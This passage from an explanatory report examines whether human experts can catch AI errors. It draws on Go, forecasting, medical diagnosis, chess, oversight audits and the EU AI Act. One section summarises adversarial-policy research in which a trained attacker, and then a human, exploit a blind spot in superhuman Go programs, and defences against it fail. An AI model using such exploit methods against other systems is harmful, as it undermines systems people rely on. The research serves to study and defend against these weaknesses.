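No study seems to have made these comparisons, and they would be difficult. Professionals without AI training are now hard to find, so the earlier group would have to come from old game records. But two games rarely reach the same position after the opening, and errors are rarest in the opening. Researchers might do better to randomly assign some amateurs in a group to train with an AI, then show the whole group late positions.

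Even good data from Go might make other professions look safer than they are. A professional Go player who finds a flaw in a popular AI pattern can use it to win games, so players have a reason to look for the AI's errors, and a widely shared error is unlikely to last. A radiologist who notices that colleagues share a program's blind spot gains no such advantage, and may never learn which cancers they all missed.

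A profession can also lose diversity without copying an AI's errors. If all its members study the same patterns, they may develop shared weaknesses that the AI doesn't have. They would still be a useful check on the AI, but a panel of ten would be equivalent to fewer independent judges than before.

### Forecasters after ChatGPT

Forecasts don't need an AI to judge them, because events eventually show who was right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* tested whether forecasts on Metaculus, a public prediction site, moved towards those of language models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It used 179 questions that were open both before and after the release.

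Forecasts did shift towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20. But forecasters and models could both have been moving towards the truth as news came in, so the study separated the two influences:

$$\text{shift} = \beta_0 + \beta_1(\text{outcome} - \text{old forecast}) + \beta_2(\text{AI forecast} - \text{old forecast})$$

The estimate of $\beta_2$ was 0.023, meaning that the crowd moved about 2% of the way from its old forecast towards the AI's, after allowing for the eventual outcome. The 95% confidence interval runs from −3% to 7%, so the study can't distinguish a small influence from none. If the true effect was as large as the estimate, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting it.

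The timing also made an effect harder to find. The "after" forecast was the first recorded from February 2023, only about two months after ChatGPT's release. The AI forecasts came from later models that the forecasters could not have consulted at the time.

A second analysis compared the subject areas in which people and models were too confident that something would happen. Across five areas, the correlation between their biases was 0.87 on questions settled before ChatGPT's release and −0.28 on questions settled afterward. The apparent divergence could easily be due to chance, because the second figure is based on only 60 questions, six of them about health.

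People's errors already resembled the models' errors before ChatGPT existed, so ChatGPT could not have caused that earlier resemblance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests that the models inherited human biases from their training text. Surprising events could also produce the pattern, because they can make everyone's forecasts wrong in the same direction. In either case, a profession's errors can overlap with an AI's before its members use one, so researchers need a measurement from before adoption to show that AI caused the overlap.

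Metaculus forecasters also had less reason than Go players to follow AI. Their combined forecasts had an average squared error of 0.084, about half the 0.161 of the best model tested. Professionals who know that an AI is better than they are might behave differently.

### Similar ideas and hidden AI use

Outside games and forecasting, AI can make people's ideas more alike. Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch titled *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming*. Similar ideas are not in themselves shared errors, since a proposal for a new toy or the opening of a story has no correct answer. Similar prose is not a shared error either, because two doctors who let an AI polish their reports may sound identical and still disagree about the diagnosis.

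Similar ideas lead to shared errors when the task is to think of everything that could go wrong. Suppose five engineers each list the ways a chemical plant could fail, and each has a 40% chance of thinking of a certain fault. If they work independently, all five will miss it about 8% of the time. If they all start from the same AI's list, which also has a 40% chance of including the fault, and add nothing of their own, all five will miss it 60% of the time. Each engineer is still as likely to find the fault as before, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the loss.

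People can also privately ask an AI and submit its answer as their own judgement. In the copying model, if people would correct 40% of an AI's errors on their own but secretly copy one answer in five from that AI, the measured correction rate would be 32%, and their errors would look more like the AI's than they really are. Recent studies that recruit raters online, such as those by Shi and Xu and their colleagues, are more exposed to this problem than the image experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, which predates ChatGPT.

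The lower figure is the one that matters to an organisation that relies on such answers, because it describes the backup the organisation actually gets. Copying may also be hard to detect in a group's combined answer. Metaculus publishes a weighted median of its members' forecasts, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* points out that this median may hardly move if only a minority copy an AI. This protects the published forecast from their copying, but it also makes a stable forecast weak evidence that individual forecasters are still thinking independently.

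## Is a human backup worth having when the AI is far more accurate?

People can lose their value as a backup because the AI improves, even if they never copy it or learn its mistakes. Suppose a person is right on 80% of cases and their errors are independent of the AI's. They can correct 80% of the AI's errors, however accurate it is. If the AI is wrong on 5% of cases, the person can correct 40 errors in every 1,000 cases. If it is wrong on 0.1%, they can correct fewer than one, while still making about 200 errors of their own.

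If the errors overlap, the correction rate also falls as the AI becomes more accurate, even if φ stays the same. With a φ of 0.2, when the AI is wrong on 5% of cases, this person corrects 45% of its errors. When the AI is wrong on 1% of cases, the person corrects less than 1% of its errors, because 0.2 is then close to the highest possible φ.

### Very hard diagnoses

Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) reports that Microsoft AI's diagnostic system was right on 83% of complex cases in a study published in October 2026. Generalist physicians who could consult reference materials were right on 36%.

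An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), explains the test, which uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders medical tests. A language model with access to the full case file supplies the answers.

The AI was wrong on 17% of cases and the physicians were right on 36%, so judging by accuracy alone, the physicians could have corrected all of the AI's errors or none of them. The table shows how many of those errors they would correct under two assumptions about φ. A φ of 0.3 is about what the earlier figures implied for a physician and the best model in the study by Zöller and colleagues. For comparison, the second row uses a smaller accuracy gap on emergency cases, from Semafor's *AI outperforms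 doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), which describes a test of an OpenAI model.

| | AI right | Physicians right | AI errors corrected if φ = 0 | AI errors corrected if φ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases | 83% | 36% | 36% | 4% |
| Emergency cases | 67% | 55% | 55% | 34% |

With a φ of 0.3, physicians would correct a third of the AI's errors on the emergency cases and almost none on the very hard ones. For every very hard case that only the physicians got right, there would be about 67 that only the AI got right.

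Both comparisons leave out some of what doctors can do. Fox News notes that the Microsoft test was a simulation and that its physicians were not specialists working together. They also learned about the patient only through written answers, so they couldn't notice anything the file left out. Lapid (2026), in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, reports that the researchers next plan to test the system on patients in emergency waiting rooms.

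A hospital can also get something like a second opinion from the AI itself. Microsoft's system has a single language model play five doctors, one of whom challenges the leading diagnosis. In the 2025 version, the system's most accurate setting raised the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 model from 78.6% to 85.5%, cutting errors by about a third without a human backup.

### What happened in chess

In chess, people's contribution to human-computer teams changed as the programs improved. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) describes tournaments between 2005 and 2008 in which these teams, called centaurs, beat both the best people and the best programs. At first, the people focused on strategy and the programs on calculation. According to *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024), the former world champion Garry Kasparov observed that people later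 took on more of a "quality control" role, checking that the program's moves suited their plans.

In correspondence chess, players may use programs to choose their moves. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) gives an example of a person correcting a program's judgement. In one of Edwards's older games, the programs of the time favoured castling, which would have led to a drawn endgame with White a pawn ahead. Edwards found a rook move that led to a winning endgame instead.

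Stronger programs based on neural networks have since made such wins rare. Edwards won the 32nd world correspondence championship with only two more wins than losses, and one win resulted from a clerical error. He writes that strong events now regularly end without a win.

Two nearly perfect chess programs may draw whether or not people help them, so the many draws between teams of people and programs don't prove that people add nothing. A better test would compare a program playing alone with the same program helped by a person. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, argues that the human contribution need not disappear as programs improve, because it can move to a different part of the task.

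Shoresh also simulated a team of Leela, a very strong chess program, and Maia, a program trained to imitate human players. The team could in principle do better than either member, and a network trained to choose between them chose better than a chess expert did. But Maia only imitates people, and a machine made the better choices, so this is weak evidence for employing a person.

### When a disagreement justifies overruling the AI

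A very accurate AI makes human objections hard to use. Suppose it is wrong on 0.1% of cases, and a person disagrees with it on half of those and on 5% of the rest. In a million cases, the person objects to 500 of the AI's 1,000 errors and to 49,950 of its correct answers. A disagreement therefore means an AI error only about 1% of the time:

$$\frac{P(\text{AI wrong}\mid\text{disagreement})}{P(\text{AI right}\mid\text{disagreement})} = \frac{0.001}{0.999}\times\frac{0.50}{0.05}\approx 0.01$$

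If the questions are yes-or-no and the person's answer always replaces the AI's, the number of errors rises from 1,000 to 50,450. For an objection to be right more often than not, the person would have to object to fewer than one in 2,000 of the AI's correct answers while still catching half of its errors.

Investigating the objections could still be worthwhile. Investigators would need about 100 investigations to find each AI error, so if they always recognise an error, the work is justified when the burden of one investigation is less than about 1% of the harm an error would do. Automatically overruling the AI makes sense only if its error would do at least 100 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting a correct answer. That might be true when overruling it only briefly delays an irreversible action.

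More reviewers can narrow down the objections. If a second person reviewed the disputed cases and objected at the same rates, independently of the first, 9% of the cases to which both objected would be AI errors. With a third such reviewer, 50% of the cases to which all three objected would be AI errors. Real reviewers would do worse, because experts tend to find the same cases difficult.

### Judging a backup by serious failures

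One reply to the accuracy objection is to judge a backup by the serious failures it corrects. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 errors, of which 990 do one unit of harm each and ten do 1,000 units each. A reviewer who corrects eight serious errors and no minor ones prevents 8,000 of the 10,990 units of harm, while a reviewer who corrects half of the minor errors and no serious ones prevents 495.

This reply is right about what to measure, but it doesn't show that people correct serious failures. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes a discouraging test in which about 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses reviewed past intensive care cases and rated how worried they were about each patient. With the AI's most accurate predictions, participants distinguished emergencies from other cases 53–67% better than they did without AI, but with its most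 misleading predictions they did 96–120% worse.

The AI did poorly on some cases that nurses working without it found easy, so the nurses knew enough to correct it. But they lost that advantage when they saw misleading predictions. The researchers therefore recommend testing people separately with good, mediocre and poor AI output.

### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

The best evidence that people can avoid a far stronger AI's serious errors comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo. The program won more than 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that was much stronger than the best human players, but it was so weak at ordinary Go that it lost to human amateurs.

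It won because KataGo misjudges whether certain large groups of stones are safe. Wang and colleagues describe the resulting blunders as "severe mistakes a human would avoid". One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the games, learned to exploit the weakness without a computer's help, and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server.

KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of a game it went on to lose, and often detected the danger only one move before losing the stones. A rule that accepted confident answers would therefore have accepted its mistakes. More computing time helped, but KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games when it searched so deeply that a single move could take over an hour.

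A second Go program would be a poor backup here because several others share the weakness. Without further training, the attacking program beat Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%, and people have used the same method to beat other leading programs. In these positions, an ordinary player's judgement can be more useful than another superhuman program's.

The weakness was hard to repair. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of the program's training games from the kinds of positions it misjudged. The improved versions could beat the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers to test this defence and two others.

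| Defence | Result against a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on positions that KataGo had misjudged | The May 2024 version lost 56% of games, even with a deep search |
| Nine rounds of training against successive attackers | Lost 81% of games with a moderate search, but 4% with a deeper one |
| A different type of neural network | Lost 78% of games, even with a deep search |

The new network had the same weakness despite its different design. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is that the programs learn by playing against themselves. They also found an unrelated weakness in a version trained to resist the original attack. Their tests ended in May 2024, so later programs may be harder to beat.

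These studies don't show that a human supervisor would have protected KataGo, because the researchers did not have anyone watch its games and overrule its moves. A supervisor would have had to reject the advice of a program that was nearly always right when it disagreed with people. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before. Ordinary play had not taught people that KataGo mishandled positions they could handle themselves. Once people know about such a weakness, they could overrule the program only in those positions and avoid most mistaken objections.

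An opponent in Go can also steer the game towards the program's weak spot, which makes attacks easier than in many jobs. The lesson from Go therefore applies most directly to systems that people deliberately try to fool, such as fraud detectors.

### Outages, faulty updates and unfamiliar conditions

A human backup may be needed even if the AI's judgement is excellent, because the AI can have an outage. During an outage it gives no answer, so nobody has to choose between the AI and the expert, and it doesn't matter whether the two tend to make the same errors.

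Suppose an AI is right on 99.9% of the cases it handles but is unavailable for 0.5% of cases, all of which need an immediate answer. Without a backup, about 0.6% of all cases go wrong. A human backup who is right only 80% of the time reduces that to about 0.2%. Outages are therefore a reason to have a backup, but a second AI on a separate network and power supply might do the job better than a person.

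A faulty update is harder to notice because the AI keeps giving answers. Suppose an update raises the AI's error rate from 0.1% to 10%, and the person in the override example still objects to half of its errors and 5% of its correct answers. Objections rise from about 50 to 95 per 1,000 cases, which is far too large an increase to be chance, and just over half of them now identify real errors. A person whose objections are usually wrong can therefore still provide a useful warning by suddenly objecting more often, as long as they don't just copy the AI.

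Unfamiliar conditions can make both the AI and the person less reliable. When a new disease appears, a program may apply patterns that no longer hold. A doctor might reason from general medical knowledge instead, or might be just as confused. AI Frontiers argues that no amount of testing before use can cover every situation and that fixing one fault can introduce others, so it recommends helping people to recognise and recover from unexpected AI failures. That is sensible advice, but the nurses' results suggest that showing people the AI's output will not be enough.

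### Why rare failures are hard to predict

A correlation measured on ordinary cases may be almost no guide to rare ones. Suppose an AI is wrong on 5% of ordinary cases and a person on 20%, and the correlation between their errors (φ) is 0.2. One case in 1,000 is unusual, and each of them is wrong on half of these. The person could correct all of the AI's errors on the unusual cases, if the two are wrong on different ones, or none, if they are wrong on the same ones. φ across all cases rounds to 0.20 either way, because the unusual cases are too few to change it much.

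So neither the large gap in Microsoft's test nor the weakness in Go programs shows whether physicians would catch a diagnostic system's rare and dangerous mistakes.

Greater AI accuracy also makes the question harder to settle by experiment. If an AI is wrong on 0.1% of cases, researchers need about 100,000 cases with known answers to collect 100 errors. If people corrected half of those errors, the estimated correction rate would still have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. In a test with 304 cases, like Microsoft's, such an AI would probably make no errors.

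Wang and colleagues avoided this shortage by training a program to search for failures. Other fields could do something similar, but the failures a search finds may differ from those that happen by accident. People who correct most of the failures found by a search might still miss the accidental ones.

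## How can independent human judgement be kept and tested?

An organisation can try to stop its experts from copying an AI, inheriting its errors or losing their own skill. Researchers have tested several ways to reduce copying, but have done little work on inherited errors and almost none on preventing skill loss. A method can raise average accuracy and still lower the correction rate, so a fair comparison of methods needs both figures.

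### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The most direct way to keep experts from copying the AI is to have them record a judgement before they see its answer. Even if they change their minds, the organisation still has their unaided answer and can send disagreements to someone else, as in the breast-screening studies with separate reading. This protection is lost if the organisation considers only the final answer.

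Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran an early test of whether making people think first improves their final answers. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI offered suggestions, but on a quarter of the questions it suggested replacing an ingredient that wasn't the main source of carbohydrates.

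In some designs, participants immediately saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation. In others, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, click a button to see it, or first make their own decision, which they could then revise.

| | Chose the right ingredient to remove, all questions | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Had to decide, wait or ask first | 57% | 27% |

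Requiring people to think first did not change their average accuracy, but it more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that they corrected. They still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who worked without the AI.

Making people think first also appears to have a drawback. When the AI was right, people who saw its suggestion at once were right about 72% of the time, compared with 67% for those who had to think first. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong on only 5% of questions, making them think first would lower their average accuracy by almost four percentage points.

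The three ways of making people think did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a delay. Participants found these designs more complex, and they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced copying most. On a stricter measure, which also required choosing the best replacement ingredient, only people who enjoy demanding mental work corrected significantly more of the AI's errors. An employer can expect some staff to dislike such a system and some to gain little from it.

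### Showing evidence without a verdict

An AI can also share the evidence it has found without sharing its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini chatbot. Trained fact-checkers had already established which sentences were accurate. An AI that searched the web judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while online raters working without it judged 75.1% correctly.

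Jain and colleagues ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often the usable runs agreed. On the 280 sentences where agreement was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human vote for those sentences and the AI for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, although routing by confidence had barely helped in the studies by Xu and Shi and their colleagues. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

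They then divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The table shows results for the 280 low-confidence sentences.

| What raters saw | Right overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
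| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% is a calculation from the other figures.)

Showing people only the evidence helped them when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. When they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they missed about a quarter of the corrections they would have made unaided. An employer who looked only at overall accuracy would not notice this loss, because people shown all three were slightly more accurate than people working unaided.

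Paying raters a bonus for accuracy didn't stop them from following wrong verdicts. Another group saw one AI argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not. The arguments neither helped nor harmed this group, perhaps because the raters ignored the long text.

People who see the AI's evidence without its verdict still depend on its search. If the AI misses the decisive source or picks one-sided quotations, a careful reader may reach the same wrong conclusion as the AI. In some jobs it is also hard to separate evidence from verdict. For example, an AI's mark on a mammogram already suggests something is wrong.

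The benefit also disappeared as raters gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7%, and evidence no longer made a significant difference on the low-confidence sentences. Showing raters the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence now made them significantly less accurate than when they worked alone. Experts may be more like these experienced raters than the beginners, so an organisation should test such a tool on its own staff and test it again as they improve.

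### Preventing inherited errors

In their 2026 experiments, Vicente and Matute tested whether a warning could stop people from learning an AI's false rule. As in their earlier work, people classified tissue samples with a simulated AI that was always wrong about one type, then continued without it.

In the first experiment, some of the 175 students were told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others were told that 80% were correct, and the rest were given no figure. The other two experiments used a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased.

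| Errors on the type of sample the AI always got wrong | With the AI | Afterwards, unaided |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no figure | 29% | 19% |
| First experiment, "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| First experiment, "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Second experiment, no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Second experiment, general warning | 17% | 14% |
| Third experiment, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Third experiment, general warning | 32% | 15% |
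| Third experiment, never used the AI | 4% | 6% |

(The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.)

After the AI was removed in the third experiment, warned people would have corrected 85% of its errors, unwarned people 76%, and people who had never used it 94%. All three groups averaged between 91% and 94% accuracy across all the samples with a right answer, so average accuracy alone would have hidden most of the difference.

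The evidence that the warning works is weaker than the table suggests. In the third experiment, unwarned people later made significantly more errors than people who had never used the AI, while warned people did not. Vicente and Matute conclude from this that the warning worked, but the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not itself significant. In the first experiment, these two groups differed clearly only towards the end of the assisted phase. The second experiment is the best evidence that warnings help, because the difference was significant across both phases.

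A warning takes almost no effort to give, and in the first experiment it didn't make people less accurate on samples the AI got right. But participants read it only minutes before the task, and someone who sees the same message every day may stop noticing it. A warning that named the type of case the AI gets wrong would probably work better, but an organisation can only give one if it already knows about that weakness.

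Experts could also train in different ways. If three radiologists learn from three different programs, a false rule from one program is less likely to reach all of them. This helps less if the programs share errors, as language models often do. Timing may matter too, since He and colleagues found that students' errors became less alike when they used AI in early practice but not when they used it only in training.

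An organisation could also keep some experts who train mainly without AI. They can't pick up errors directly from a system they have never used, but they also miss what it could teach them. Their errors may therefore differ from the AI's because they include mistakes that training with AI would have prevented.

In the earlier example, the AI is right on 95% of cases, so it makes 50 errors in 1,000. A second reader can correct some of those errors but will also object to some of the 950 correct answers.

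| Second reader | Reader's own accuracy | AI errors corrected | Mistaken objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without AI | 80% | 40 | 190 |
| Trained with AI, learned from it and inherited its errors | 87.5% | 20 | 95 |
| Trained with AI and only learned from it | 89.5% | 40 | 95 |

The reader trained without AI corrects 20 more AI errors than the reader who learned those errors from AI training, but also raises 95 more mistaken objections. If someone investigates every objection, the reader trained without AI is the better choice when missing an AI error does more harm than about five unnecessary investigations. If the expert decides alone, AI training is better despite the inherited errors, because it reduces the expert's mistakes from 200 to 125.

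The last row would be better than either. One way to aim for it is to show trainees the known outcomes alongside the AI's answers, so they learn when the AI was wrong. The tissue experiments gave no such feedback while people were using the AI, and no study seems to have tested whether this feedback prevents inherited error. Until one does, keeping a minority of experts who train without AI is a reasonable precaution where missed errors are very harmful.

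### Practising without the AI

Regular unaided work is the obvious remedy for deskilling, but no study seems to have compared experts who practise on a schedule with experts who don't. The raters in the study by Jain and colleagues improved with practice, but they were learning a new task, and the better ones may have been more likely to return. In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors still worked without the AI on some days, yet their detection rate fell. If they did lose skill, that much unaided work was not enough to prevent it.

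When the AI is more accurate than the expert, unaided practice on live cases exposes the people concerned to more errors. If the AI is right on 95% of cases and the expert on 80%, leaving one case in 20 to the expert alone adds about 7.5 errors per 1,000 cases. Experts can avoid this by practising on old cases with known outcomes, which also gives them the feedback that daily work often lacks.

If experts record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, they get practice on every case and patients still benefit from the AI. This takes up the experts' time, though, and organisations often buy the AI to save that time.

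### Auditing the human backup

None of these methods guarantees independent judgement, so an organisation that relies on human backup should measure it. An audit could work as follows:

1. Sample cases at random from ordinary work, including those where the staff and the AI agreed. Disagreements alone cannot reveal joint errors.
2. Save the AI's answers, and have experts judge the same cases without seeing them or consulting any other AI.
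3. Establish the right answers separately, using biopsies, later events or a panel that sees neither judgement.
4. Count the joint errors, the AI errors that the experts corrected, and the correct AI answers that they rejected.
5. Run a second AI on the same cases to see whether it would correct more errors than the experts do.
6. Repeat the audit every year with new cases, and compare the experts with the original version of the AI as well as the current one.

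The last step is necessary because an improved AI may make only the errors that are hardest to correct. The correction rate would then fall even if the experts had not changed. If the rate also falls when experts check the original version on cases of similar difficulty, their judgement has probably become worse or more like the AI's. Shi and colleagues likewise kept the AI's answers fixed when they compared people with and without assistance.

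The counts also limit how much any method of combining the two could gain. Let $\Omega$ be the share of all cases on which only the human is right, and $R$ the share on which only the AI is right. A perfect selector would then beat the better of the two by

$$\min\{\Omega, R\}$$

If an AI is wrong on 1% of cases and experts correct 40% of those errors, then $\Omega$, the share of all cases in which experts correct the AI, is 0.4%. Even a perfect method for choosing between the AI's answer and the expert's could therefore add at most 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy.

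Establishing the correct answers takes particular care when the AI is very accurate. Suppose the AI is wrong on 1% of yes-or-no cases and the answer key is wrong on a different 1%. Half of the AI's apparent errors are then mistakes in the answer key. If experts correct 40% of the AI's real errors and are right on 85% of other cases, they would appear to correct only about 28% of its errors.

### How many cases an audit needs

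At a 1% error rate, 10,000 cases contain about 100 AI errors. If experts corrected 40% of them, that estimate of the correction rate would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. If the true rate fell to 30% by the following year, two audits of this size would have about a one-in-three chance of detecting the change. To raise that chance to 80%, each audit would need about 350 AI errors, or 35,000 cases.

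An archive of cases with known outcomes can save most of the experts' time. The auditor runs the AI on all 10,000 cases, then gives the experts the AI's 100 errors mixed with perhaps 300 cases it got right. The experts make 400 judgements instead of 10,000, and the estimate of the correction rate is about as precise. The joint error rate is the AI's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors that the experts didn't correct, here 1% × 60%, or 0.6%. But experts may judge differently if they notice that the set contains unusually many difficult cases.

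### Planted errors

An easier test is to insert wrong AI answers into ordinary work and count how many the reviewers catch. An auditor can plant 100 errors without searching through 10,000 cases for real ones, and already knows the right answers. The test works for people who check the AI's output, but not for second readers, who never see it.

Planted errors may not resemble real failures, which often occur in cases that people also find hard. In the 2004 mammography experiment, readers without the program recognised the cancers it had marked far more often than those it had left unmarked. An auditor who planted errors by deleting correct marks would mostly test readers on easy cancers, so the test would exaggerate how many real failures they catch.

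Planting the AI's own past errors is more realistic than inventing new ones, although a newer version may fail in other ways. The auditor must also make sure that no planted error affects a real decision. Reviewers who know about the tests may be more alert than usual, so catching planted errors is only weak evidence that they would catch real ones. Missing them is more informative, because reviewers who miss easy planted errors will probably miss harder real ones.

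### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. This oversight must involve more than a person's presence, but the Act doesn't generally require independent judgement.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, notice faults, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Organisations using the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the Commission's *Article 26* page. A reviewer who sees the AI's answer before judging each case could meet all these conditions. Article 14 sets no minimum correction rate and doesn't require the person and the AI to do better together than either does alone, though Jain and colleagues call this complementarity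 a requirement for effective oversight under the article.

The law comes closest to requiring independent human judgement for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in camera footage. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. But they are checking a match the system has already proposed, so they can still be biased towards accepting it. The rule has exceptions for police, migration, border and asylum work where the requirement would be disproportionate under European or national law.

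*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on AI providers and so doesn't adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. The experiments support this criticism. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, a warning barely reduced errors while the AI was on, but when Jain and colleagues changed what people saw, this greatly changed how far those people followed wrong verdicts.

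These oversight rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses such as biometric identification, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also weakened a duty on staff training. Employers must support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

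Even when the rules apply, organisations will generally have to keep a system's automatic logs for only six months. An audit like the one above may need the AI's answers for much longer, because a missed breast cancer, for example, may not appear until the next screening three years later.
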